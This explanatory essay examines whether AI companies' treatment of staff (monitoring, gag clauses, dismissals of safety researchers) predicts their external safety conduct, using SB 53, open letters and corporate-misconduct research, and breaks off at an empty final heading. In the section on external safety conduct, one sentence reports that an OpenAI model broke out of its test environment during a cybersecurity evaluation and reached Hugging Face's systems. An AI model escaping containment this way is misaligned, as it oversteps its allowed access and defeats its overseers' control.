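# Does an AI company's treatment of its own staff predict how responsibly it handles AI safety?

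## What staff treatment and external safety conduct mean here

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, do most of their safety work out of public view. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, choose safeguards and investigate what goes wrong, and outsiders mostly learn what the companies decide to publish. Their treatment of staff is sometimes easier to see, because contracts leak, dismissed researchers talk to reporters, and employees occasionally write open letters. Journalists, campaigners and safety evaluators may then take it as a clue to how a company will behave towards everyone else.

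In October 2026, just after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, was drawing a conclusion about safety conduct from how a company treated its staff. That inference could be wrong, because a company might gag its staff and still test its models with great care, or run an open and pleasant workplace and release models it has barely tested.

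Outsiders rely on indirect evidence because they have little direct evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that most information about developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they make public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the models' effects once in use.

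In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter, 13 current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They said the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. If they are right, a company's treatment of its staff may be a sign of how it behaves, and it also affects how much outsiders can find out about that behaviour.

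### Monitoring, speech restrictions and responses to concerns

*Staff practices* means how a company monitors its workforce, restricts what staff may say, and responds when they raise concerns.

Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in April 2026 Meta was installing monitoring software on US employees' work computers. The software was meant to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots as training data for AI agents that can operate a computer. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta says it will not use the data in performance reviews, though employees asked how the tool would avoid capturing private health or financial details. xAI's monitoring had a more ordinary managerial aim. The company told its tutors, who help train its models, to install software that records their screens and their use of apps and websites,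 even if they had no company computer. People Matters reports that after questions from a news outlet, xAI let tutors who were waiting for a company laptop delay the installation.

According to the companies, neither programme exists to catch people who talk to regulators or the press. Monitoring can also be part of good safety practice. Bommasani and colleagues list detecting insider threats among the ways to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. An outsider can therefore learn little from keystroke logging alone. Its purpose and who sees the results matter more.

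Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is the current example of speech restrictions. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relays a *Washington Post* report that staff in London object to a clause against criticising the company, which many of them signed as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and one said that even if no court would enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google replies, in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), that it does not hold people who have left to the clause, and that newly hired staff now sign different terms. Assessing any such restriction therefore means establishing three separate facts: what the contract says, whether the company enforces it, and what staff believe will happen if they speak, since a clause that the company never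 invokes can still keep them quiet.

The dismissals at OpenAI show how a company's response to concerns can be disputed. All three researchers had posted publicly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, particularly in work with an external organisation that evaluates AI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, so an outsider who records the case as either retaliation or routine discipline is taking a side.

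### What the contracts hide

A *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract term that forbids revealing a company's confidential information. It may be part of an employment contract or a settlement. Fortune (2023) gives the example of an employee who settles a sexual harassment complaint and is then barred from discussing the allegations. At an AI company, the confidential information might include source code, an unreleased model's abilities or safety test results. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, and even Hilton and colleagues accept that companies may protect trade secrets.

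A *non-disparagement clause* forbids criticising the company, even with true or public information. Shen (2024), an employment lawyer, explains in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that such clauses have for years been standard in US separation agreements, in which the departing employee promises silence in exchange for money. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that many courts have found truthful statements disparaging, and describes a Georgia case in which former employees breached a settlement by passing on accurate information about their old employer.

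An NDA stops employees from disclosing facts, whereas a non-disparagement clause stops them from criticising the company, even though they are the people best placed to interpret those facts. Suppose an engineer resigns because her company cut the testing of a new model from six weeks to one. If she has signed only an NDA, she cannot reveal the figures, but she can say that she left because she no longer trusts the company's testing, and a regulator or reporter can then start asking questions. If she has signed only a non-disparagement clause, she may be free to describe her work in neutral terms, but she cannot say that the testing was inadequate, even if the company has published the one-week figure itself.

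An NDA can also cover the existence of a non-disparagement clause. Outsiders then do not know that former staff have promised to keep quiet, and may take their silence for contentment. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison (2024) quotes, the exit agreement that OpenAI used until 2024 had this feature and put the signers' *vested equity* (company shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned) at stake. This threat differs from the ordinary bargain that Shen describes. In a normal severance deal, the company offers something extra for silence, and an employee who declines is no worse off. When vested equity is at stake, an employee who refuses to keep quiet can lose what they have already earned, which at a fast-growing AI company can be worth millions of dollars.

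A *carve-out* is an exception in a contract or policy, such as one that allows reports to a regulator. Legislators can also impose one by statute. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law for developers of the most capable models, bars contracts and policies that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. The exception covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't cover reports to journalists or independent evaluators. A contract can therefore include a lawful carve-out and still bar most staff from disclosing anything to most outsiders.

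### Whistleblowing and retaliation

*Whistleblowing* means reporting wrongdoing or danger, whether inside the company, to an authority or evaluator, or to the public. *Retaliation* means punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissal or demotion. The motive is hard to prove because a company seldom gives the concern as its reason and can usually point to another one. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, remark that almost no one can prove retaliation in such a case, and that colleagues who stay behind draw their own conclusions. SB 53 splits the burden of proof. The employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. An outsider reading news reports has no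 such procedure for working out why a company dismissed or demoted someone.

Hilton and colleagues complained in 2024 of another gap in whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts even though many of the risks that worry AI researchers are legal. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which might break no law. SB 53 has since changed this in California by requiring large developers to comply with their own *safety frameworks*, the published rules by which a company tests and safeguards its most capable models. The statute protects covered employees who report that the company has violated the law's transparency rules, which includes breaching its own framework. It also protects their disclosures about catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion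 in damage. Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting only this second kind of disclosure.

### External safety conduct

*External safety conduct* means the things a company does that affect outsiders' safety: testing, keeping commitments, disclosing incidents, and being candid with regulators and evaluators. Someone outside the company must be able to check this conduct. A forecast of "responsible behaviour" in general could never be proved wrong, because the company's supporters and critics would each find something to confirm their view. SB 53 helps by turning several vague ideals into duties with deadlines, most of which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

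| Conduct | What an outsider can check | Nearest duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments kept or dropped | Did the company do what its safety framework promised? If it weakened a promise, did it announce the change? | Comply with the framework; publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Testing before release | Did the company publish test results by the release date, and did they cover the dangers that its framework names? | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results before or at release |
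| Incident disclosure | How many days passed between discovery and disclosure? Did important facts come out later from someone else? | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Access for outside evaluators | How much time and how deep an access did they get? Who paid them, and what could they publish? | State how far third parties took part in the assessments; no minimum level of access |
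| Candour with lawmakers and regulators | Do the company's statements match its internal documents and its later actions? | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk |

An *outside evaluator* is a person or organization, independent of the company, that assesses its models or safety practices. The questions about access follow Bommasani and colleagues, who point out that an external test can mean very different things depending on how thorough it is and whether the company pays the testers or limits what they may reveal.

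Legal compliance is too low a standard for some of these rows. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A count of only the incidents that companies must report by law could easily miss such an event. Measures of how quickly and fully companies disclose incidents should therefore also cover near-misses that come to light but that the law doesn't require companies to report.

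That last condition is hard to meet because outsiders often learn of a broken promise or a misleading statement from an employee. A company that effectively silences its staff may therefore have a cleaner public record than one that lets them talk, and a simple comparison would make it look safer. Counting the same episode twice can cause the opposite error. The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI concern both staff treatment and dealings with an external evaluator. If a researcher counts them as both bad staff practice and bad external conduct, the two will appear related because of the double counting.

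### Going together, coming before, and causing

People who say that staff treatment "tells you something" about safety may mean any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest sense of "predict" is *correlation*, meaning that companies that treat staff badly also tend to behave worse on safety. Comparing many companies at a single moment could establish this but would not show which came first.

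Staff practices *predict* external conduct only if an evaluator can see them before that conduct occurs and they improve the forecast beyond what the evaluator already knows. Suppose a company has dropped two safety commitments in the past year, and a leaked contract then turns out to contain a non-disparagement clause. Such clauses may correlate with carelessness across the industry, but this one may add nothing to the forecast because the dropped commitments already suggest that the company is careless. Staff practices are most useful for prediction when there is little direct evidence of a company's safety conduct, for example because it is young or publishes little.

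*Causation* means that changing the staff practice would change the conduct. If fear of dismissal stops engineers from reporting a failed test, and managers then release a model they would otherwise have held back, the practice has caused the release. But the same correlation could have other explanations. Pressure to release products quickly might lead managers both to cut testing and to lose patience with staff who object. Or the conduct could cause the practice, as when a company tightens its staff contracts because it already has something to hide. In either case, an evaluator could use the staff practice as a warning sign, but a legislator who banned it might find that safety conduct stayed the same.

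### The likelihood ratio

How much should a given sign move an evaluator's opinion? The standard measure is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more often the sign appears in careless companies than in careful ones. If, to take invented figures, 60% of careless companies and 20% of careful companies threaten departing staff with the loss of vested equity, then

likelihood ratio = 60% ÷ 20% = 3.

The evaluator multiplies their prior odds that the company is careless by this ratio. Someone who started at 1 to 1 should move to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that it is careless. Someone who started at 1 to 4 should move only to 3 to 4, or about 43%, and would still think the company more likely to be careful than careless.

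A ratio of 1 means that the sign is equally common in both groups and so carries no information, even if the practice is unpleasant for staff. Ordinary non-disparagement clauses in severance deals may have a ratio close to 1, since Shen says they are widespread. "Careless" also has to refer to a particular row of the table, because a practice that makes a company slower to disclose incidents need not make it worse at testing. The sign also has to be something outsiders can observe, such as an employee's public complaint. A complaint is a different sign from the mistreatment that prompted it, and may be more common at companies where staff feel safe complaining.

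## Why the two might be linked, and why they might not

An evaluator who lacks the data to estimate a likelihood ratio can still ask why careless companies would treat their staff differently from careful ones. There are four plausible reasons: the same pressures may shape how a company treats its staff and how it handles safety, fear may keep staff from passing on bad news, cautious people may leave, or managers may have something to hide. All four could apply at the same company, but which staff practices matter depends on the reason.

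### A common cause

A company's leaders decide both how fast to release products and how to treat employees who object. If a rival is about to release a better model, managers may cut testing short to keep up. They may also see a researcher who complains as a threat to the release date and move her to another team, when without that pressure they would have listened to her.

Former employees have described how competitive pressure affects safety. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company (one that builds the most capable models) to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, recalls that Anthropic seemed reluctant to make any decision that risked its position. One example Zarkesh gives is that the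 company removed a commitment to pause its progress under certain conditions, whatever its rivals did.

However, neither of them says that the pressure made Anthropic treat its staff worse, so they support only half of the argument. Competition also cannot explain why one company behaves worse than another if it affects all of them equally. In that case, the common cause would have to be something that varies between companies, such as impatient leadership or a shortage of money.

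If this explanation is right, staff treatment and safety conduct should worsen at about the same time, for instance before a major release or after a change of leadership. Almost any sign of bad management, such as abrupt layoffs, should then predict poor safety conduct as well as a gag clause does.

### Blocked information

The management researchers Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about potential problems. A shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, describes how this begins with managers who fear criticism, especially from subordinates. These managers may also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They therefore seldom ask for feedback and react badly when they get it. Staff compare notes and decide that speaking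 up is dangerous or pointless, though they may exaggerate the danger. If a colleague who dissented misses a promotion, for example, others may conclude that the dissent was the reason even when it wasn't. Managers then take the silence for agreement, and errors persist until the company can no longer hide them from owners or creditors.

An engineer at an AI company might notice that colleagues ran a safety test on the wrong version of a model, but say nothing. Her manager could then approve the release, and the company could tell a regulator, in good faith but wrongly, that the model passed.

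Morrison and Milliken report that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. They also cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. These figures suggest that silence is common, though they don't measure harm to outsiders. If silence is common almost everywhere, finding some of it at a particular company should not change an evaluator's view of that company much. In a later interview study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found that people most often kept quiet because they feared being seen negatively and damaging their relationships as a result, a fear that could persist even if a company removed every gag clause from its contracts.

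Employees may also withhold or alter what they tell an outside reviewer, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Those who gain financially when the company's value rises also have a shared interest in not delaying a release.

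Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, say that something like this is happening there. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's safety oversight bodies that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts as they used to. If conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, they wrote, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They are parties to the dispute, and they wrote about a week after the dismissals, too soon to show that any fault went unreported.

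If this explanation is right, speech restrictions and punishment should harm safety. Access logs, the records of who opened which files, should do so only if staff believe that managers use them to find critics. Strict NDAs should reduce disclosure to outsiders but leave internal testing sound, as long as staff can argue freely with their managers. Fear of dismissal should damage both disclosure and testing. The harm should be greatest for faults that only staff can see, and smallest for those that outsiders can find by testing the released model.

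### Selection

Some people who disagree with a company leave instead of keeping quiet. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"), and that loyalty makes them more inclined to stay and complain. He also argued that complaints can weaken when leaving is easy, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. For example, the Nigerian railways stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries.

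In an AI company, the process might start when a cautious researcher loses an argument about testing, or sees a colleague punished for having one, and takes a job elsewhere. The remaining objectors are then easier to outvote, so more of them leave, and eventually nobody objects to a proposal that would once have caused an argument.

Safety-minded researchers do move between companies. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike had left OpenAI to do much the same job at Anthropic, and took the wave of resignations from OpenAI as a sign that top researchers will leave if they think their company is on a dangerous path. But people who resign for that reason are reacting to the company's safety conduct, however it treated them. Their departure may make an already careless company more careless.

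The sorting is also far from complete. Benton reports that many safety researchers feel trapped because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, important staff members who stayed endorsed it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Some people with safety concerns also join AI companies. Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* a move from a grant-making foundation to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

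An anonymous survey could help distinguish blocked information, where staff are afraid to speak, from selection, where the worried staff have left. If staff are afraid, the survey should reveal worries they don't voice openly, but if the worried staff have left, it should find few worries, and an evaluator might wrongly find that reassuring. A company could also recover faster from blocked information than from selection, because ending a gag policy could bring out suppressed concerns within weeks but would not bring back the people who had resigned.

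### Deliberate concealment

When information is blocked, managers may not know what is wrong, or they may know and use contracts or threats to stop others from finding out. Homewood and colleagues point to a possible motive: evidence that a company knew of potential harm and did not respond properly could help establish negligence in a later court case. A manager who fears such a case has a reason to discourage staff from sharing concerns with a reviewer.

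If a company imposes a restriction to conceal a problem, we would expect it to tighten its terms after the problem arises, press them hardest on the people who know about it, and resist exceptions that would let those people talk to a regulator. We would also expect internal documents to show that leaders had been warned about the problem. The other explanations for the restriction don't require this pattern.

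Google DeepMind's non-disparagement clause fits this pattern poorly, because the company could not have known when it hired staff what they would later want to criticise. OpenAI's old exit agreement fits better, because it applied to people who were leaving and required them to keep its gag clause secret. But managers may have wanted only to hide an embarrassing contract.

### Secrecy as a safety measure

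A company that handles safety responsibly might instead be stricter with its staff, because a company that believes its models are dangerous should go to great lengths to stop anyone from stealing them. Homewood and colleagues argue that the theft of model weights threatens national security, and that unwritten knowledge of how a company develops its models could be similarly damaging. They cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach sensitive data from the bank Capital One.

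Proposed safeguards for outside reviewers include logging every file a reviewer opens, limiting access by role, and keeping documents in special rooms with escorts. Employees often have more access than a visiting reviewer, so the same reasoning applies to them. If a test shows a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a responsible company would also not want every employee to be free to publish the details.

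On this view, careful companies should monitor *more* than careless ones, and the extra monitoring should cluster around model weights and hazardous results. An evaluator who counted every access log as a mark against a company would then rank the companies in the wrong order. (Whether monitoring makes workers more or less honest is a separate question, which researchers have studied in experiments.)

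The security argument does not justify every restriction. An engineer's remark that testing was rushed does not help a thief steal model weights, so protecting weights cannot justify a non-disparagement clause. Companies also keep some information secret mainly for competitive reasons. Zarkesh says that figures on how well base models predict text are among frontier companies' most closely guarded information, yet OpenAI chose to publish its own in November 2026. Secrecy can even harm safety by limiting collaboration with outside experts. Korbak and colleagues say that safety researchers rely on working closely with these experts to deal with the risks they find.

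How clear a company's rules are may help an evaluator judge whether they are meant to protect secrets or intimidate staff. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, and Homewood and colleagues advise companies to explain to staff what their confidentiality agreements cover. A company whose real worry is theft has good reason to make its rules clear, because people keep secrets better when they know what is secret. Vague rules protect secrets less well but are effective at making staff nervous.

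### Boilerplate, scarce talent and moral licensing

A gag clause may reveal nothing about a company's leaders, because lawyers reuse standard wording and the leaders may never have thought about it. If so, managers are likely to invoke the clause rarely and drop it readily once somebody complains. That would be a good reason to doubt that they intended to conceal anything, but the clause could still block information, because it can frighten staff whoever drafted it.

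Good treatment of staff can also be a misleading sign. Top AI researchers are so scarce that companies may end up paying repeatedly to recruit or keep the same few people, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that pay packages for the most sought-after have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies give their researchers wide freedom to post about rivals and the AI race. A company might offer such pay and freedom only because it needs to keep its researchers, and still treat the public badly.

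If a company treats staff well because they are scarce, it should treat people better the harder they are to replace. An evaluator would learn more from how it treats less powerful workers, such as the tutors whom xAI told to install monitoring software, than from how it treats star researchers. But scarcity could also link good treatment to safety. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain top researchers. If so, the researchers' bargaining power would improve both their own treatment and the company's conduct.

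*Moral licensing* is the idea in psychology that people who have behaved well in one respect feel freer to behave badly in another. Leaders proud of their open workplace might feel less need to prove their good faith to a regulator. This is the only one of these arguments in which treating staff better should itself make a company behave worse towards outsiders.

Zarkesh describes something close to this at Anthropic. People who believe that their company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. This is suggestive evidence of licensing at best. Competition alone could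 have produced the same shift, and licensing normally refers to good already done, whereas people here justified compromises by the good they expected to do. Zarkesh also credits the company with real sacrifices, including a delay to its next major training run.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Selection became a practical question on 8 October 2026, when Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had himself spent years believing what he needed to believe to carry on with work he loved. He argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected each company's claim that only it can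 be trusted to get there first, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on trying to make their own work as safe as possible. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build AI that stays under human control, wants to recruit such people.

The objection is that the companies would carry on without their internal critics. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that safety ideas can reach a finished product more directly from inside a company, where a manager's job is to persuade the people who decide. Korbak and colleagues, who had good reason to be bitter, urged the people still at OpenAI to keep holding the company to its mission.

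The weight of this objection depends on whether insiders change decisions. Employees told Curi they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers, and the company's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. But OpenAI says its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology, and executives were also facing a political backlash. These examples concern lobbying and donations, and a release date is probably harder to change because revenue depends on it.

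Some people would stay mainly to sound the alarm in an emergency. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that this probably wouldn't work for most of them, since companies are likely to reserve crucial information for senior researchers and to tighten access as the stakes rise. A junior engineer might stay for years without seeing the information she would need to raise an alarm.

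People can keep criticising an AI company after they leave it. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, and explained why in public. Whether others do the same depends partly on what they have signed, so a non-disparagement clause makes Bengio's advice harder to follow and less useful to the public. Bengio addressed staff at every frontier company, so a researcher who follows his advice may be leaving one that treats its staff well. An evaluator who counts departures therefore needs to know the reasons for them.

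## Company-level statistics on staff mistreatment and other misconduct

There are too few frontier AI companies to test these explanations statistically. Accounting researchers have tested similar ideas on thousands of ordinary US companies, because government agencies keep records of unpaid wages, workplace injuries and accounting fraud. Their studies are the closest evidence on whether companies that treat staff badly also break other rules, and which happens first, though they do not cover gag clauses or AI safety.

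### Unpaid wages and false accounts

*Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* (Raghunandan, 2021) examines whether companies that underpay their workers also mislead their investors. *Wage theft* means denying employees pay or benefits that the law requires, such as by not paying for overtime or making people work through paid breaks. Raghunandan took violations from a database compiled by the non-profit Good Jobs First and matched them to the accounts of large listed companies, roughly 1,800 of them according to The Journalist's Resource. The sample covers 16,692 *firm-years* (one company observed for one year) from 2004 to 2015. In 9.4% of these firm-years, the company was committing wage theft that inspectors caught then or later.

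Raghunandan first looked at financial pressure. Investors can react badly when a listed company's earnings fall even slightly short of analysts' forecasts. A company that exactly meets the forecast, or beats it by no more than two cents a share, may have strained to meet it. Wage theft was 1.3 percentage points more common in such years, about 14% above the average rate. Raghunandan compared each company with itself in other years, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain the result, and controlled for the number of employees, debt, profitability and sales growth.

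Executives probably tolerate wage theft rather than plan it. Raghunandan told The Journalist's Resource that they look for ways to cut costs and let it be known that "we're going to look the other way if you cut some corners". But they seem to respond to personal risk. Between 2008 and 2013, some US appeals courts made it harder to hold executives personally liable for wage theft, while others made it easier. Wage theft rose by about four percentage points among companies based where liability fell, and dropped by about two points where liability rose. Since the courts were not reacting to how most of these companies behaved, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison with earnings forecasts.

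Raghunandan then compared wage theft with financial misconduct, defined as accounting that led either to an enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, or to a settlement with investors who sued. In about 4% of firm-years, the company met this definition in the same year or the next. Across 12,071 firm-years, Raghunandan found no significant link between the two after controlling for size, profitability, debt and other known predictors of fraud. Taken alone, this result suggests that wage theft is not a useful warning sign of financial misconduct.

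A pattern appeared when Raghunandan separated the years before inspectors caught the company from the years in which they did:

- While the wage theft was undetected, companies were 1.8 percentage points *less* likely to commit financial misconduct than companies with no wage theft, a reduction of nearly 45%.
- Once inspectors had caught them, the likelihood was 2.1 points higher than it had been before detection.

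Raghunandan's explanation is that companies treat wage theft and false accounting as substitutes. Both raise reported profits, so a company that underpays workers has less need to falsify its accounts. Repeat offenders face higher penalties and more inspections, so some companies caught underpaying workers turn to falsifying their accounts instead. In line with this, companies that inspectors had caught were 16 percentage points less likely to commit wage theft in the following three years.

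Wage theft tends to come before financial misconduct, but it is of limited use to an outsider trying to predict that misconduct. Companies that inspectors had caught committing wage theft were only 0.3 percentage points more likely to commit financial misconduct than companies that had committed none (2.1 minus 1.8). Raghunandan expresses this as 7.5% more likely. Each of the two estimates is uncertain by about a percentage point, so the true difference could easily be zero.

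Exposure can also make a company behave better. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) compared companies that faced whistleblowing allegations with similar companies that did not, and found that the accused companies misreported less for at least two years afterwards. Perhaps companies expect closer scrutiny of their accounts when they have a known whistleblower, but not when they are in trouble with wage inspectors.

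Raghunandan also tested violations of workplace safety, environmental and consumer protection rules. Companies that regulators caught breaking these rules were not significantly more likely to commit financial misconduct. This counts against the idea that a common cause, such as impatient leadership, makes a company worse at everything. Raghunandan suggests that getting caught is most informative when outsiders could not otherwise have seen the misconduct. For example, neighbours may notice pollution, but usually only managers and the affected workers know about unpaid overtime.

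The main weakness is that the study counts only misconduct that somebody caught. This is a bigger problem for fraud, which can stay hidden for years, than for wage violations. Inspectors carry out more than 20,000 wage investigations a year. The two kinds of misconduct would also seem more closely related than they are if one agency tipped off another. Raghunandan thinks such tip-offs are unlikely, because the SEC's enforcement manual does not mention the Department of Labor and none of the investor lawsuits mentioned a wage case.

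### Pressure that reaches workers and outsiders

Raghunandan took the test for earnings pressure from Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), which used it to study workplace injuries. Caskey and Ozel matched the injury records that individual workplaces sent to the US safety regulator with the parent companies' finances. The data cover 868 companies and more than 35,000 workplace-years from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. When the parent company had just met or narrowly beaten its forecast, the median workplace reported 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 otherwise. With controls, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher, and Caskey and Ozel's own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), gives the increase as roughly 12%.

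They found signs of two causes. In companies under pressure, injuries were more common where each employee produced more, which suggests people were working faster or longer. Injuries were also more common where the company had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. This is only a rough measure of safety spending, which company accounts do not list separately. The link between pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and in companies that depended on government contracts, for which a poor safety record can disqualify a bidder. Pressure therefore seems to do less harm when managers face consequences for injuries.

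These results are correlations. A late rush of orders could both help a company narrowly meet its forecast and cause injuries, even if managers had never thought about the forecast.

The injured people were also employees, whereas a company's external safety conduct affects outsiders. Other researchers have since applied the idea to pollution. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which US companies released 15% more toxins when their earnings were close to the forecast than when they missed or beat it by a wide margin. A 2021 study found higher toxic gas emissions from Chinese state-owned companies under earnings pressure. The same kind of pressure thus seems to harm both workers and neighbours, as the common-cause explanation predicts. But the researchers studied injuries and pollution separately, so their results don't show whether the companies that injured the most workers also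 polluted the most, which an evaluator would need to know to infer one from the other.

Attention from the stock market can also protect workers. Bradley, Mao and Zhang's *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts. These companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts. Scrutiny from analysts is different from pressure to meet short-term targets, although listed companies usually face both.

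### Why more complaints can be a good sign

Most large companies run a hotline or website where employees can report misconduct anonymously, and US law requires listed companies to have such a system. If one company received 300 reports and a similar company received 30, an outsider might assume that the first had more problems.

Stubben and Welch (2018) found otherwise in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*. They used anonymised records from NAVEX, the largest supplier of internal whistleblowing systems. The records covered nearly two million reports at about 1,000 listed companies, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. Stubben and Welch measured how actively each company used its system, partly by the number of reports, and then counted the significant lawsuits against it.

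More active use went with less legal trouble. For an increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies typically differ), they found:

| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlement costs |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Researchers reported in a 2018 summary that they had found no sign that companies with busy hotlines had more employees reporting to regulators. The version of the study they published in 2020 also linked more hotline reports to fewer and smaller government fines, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

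The result makes sense because the number of reports depends on both how many problems a company has and what share of them employees report. Suppose one company has 40 problems and its staff report three-quarters of them, while another has 60 and its staff report a quarter. The first company receives 30 reports and the second only 15, although the second has more problems. The second company's managers don't know about the other 45, some of which may end in court.

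The share of misconduct that employees report varies a great deal, sometimes for mundane reasons. According to ProMarket, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of 250 companies and found that a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* points out that some executives aim for zero reports, which they can easily get by not telling staff about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable about using it. Fear of retaliation also affects reporting. A 2021 study cited by UCLA Anderson Review found that employees made more safety complaints to the authorities when unemployment benefits were higher, presumably because losing their job would cost them less.

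Busy hotlines may be a sign of good management rather than the reason these companies face fewer lawsuits, since competent managers may both encourage reports and avoid getting sued. Stubben and Welch's finding that companies used their reporting systems less if they had weaker corporate governance or showed more signs of manipulated earnings fits this explanation. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since some companies behave badly without being sued. And because the finding is an average across companies, if reports at one company suddenly double after a change of leadership, the simplest explanation may still be that something has gone wrong.

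Reporting rates at other companies are a rough benchmark. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, the highest on record. At that rate, an AI company with 2,000 employees would receive about 33 reports a year, and an outside evaluator could reasonably ask for the actual number. A company with 300 employees would receive about five, so a quarrel in one team could double the number.

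### What employees' reviews reveal

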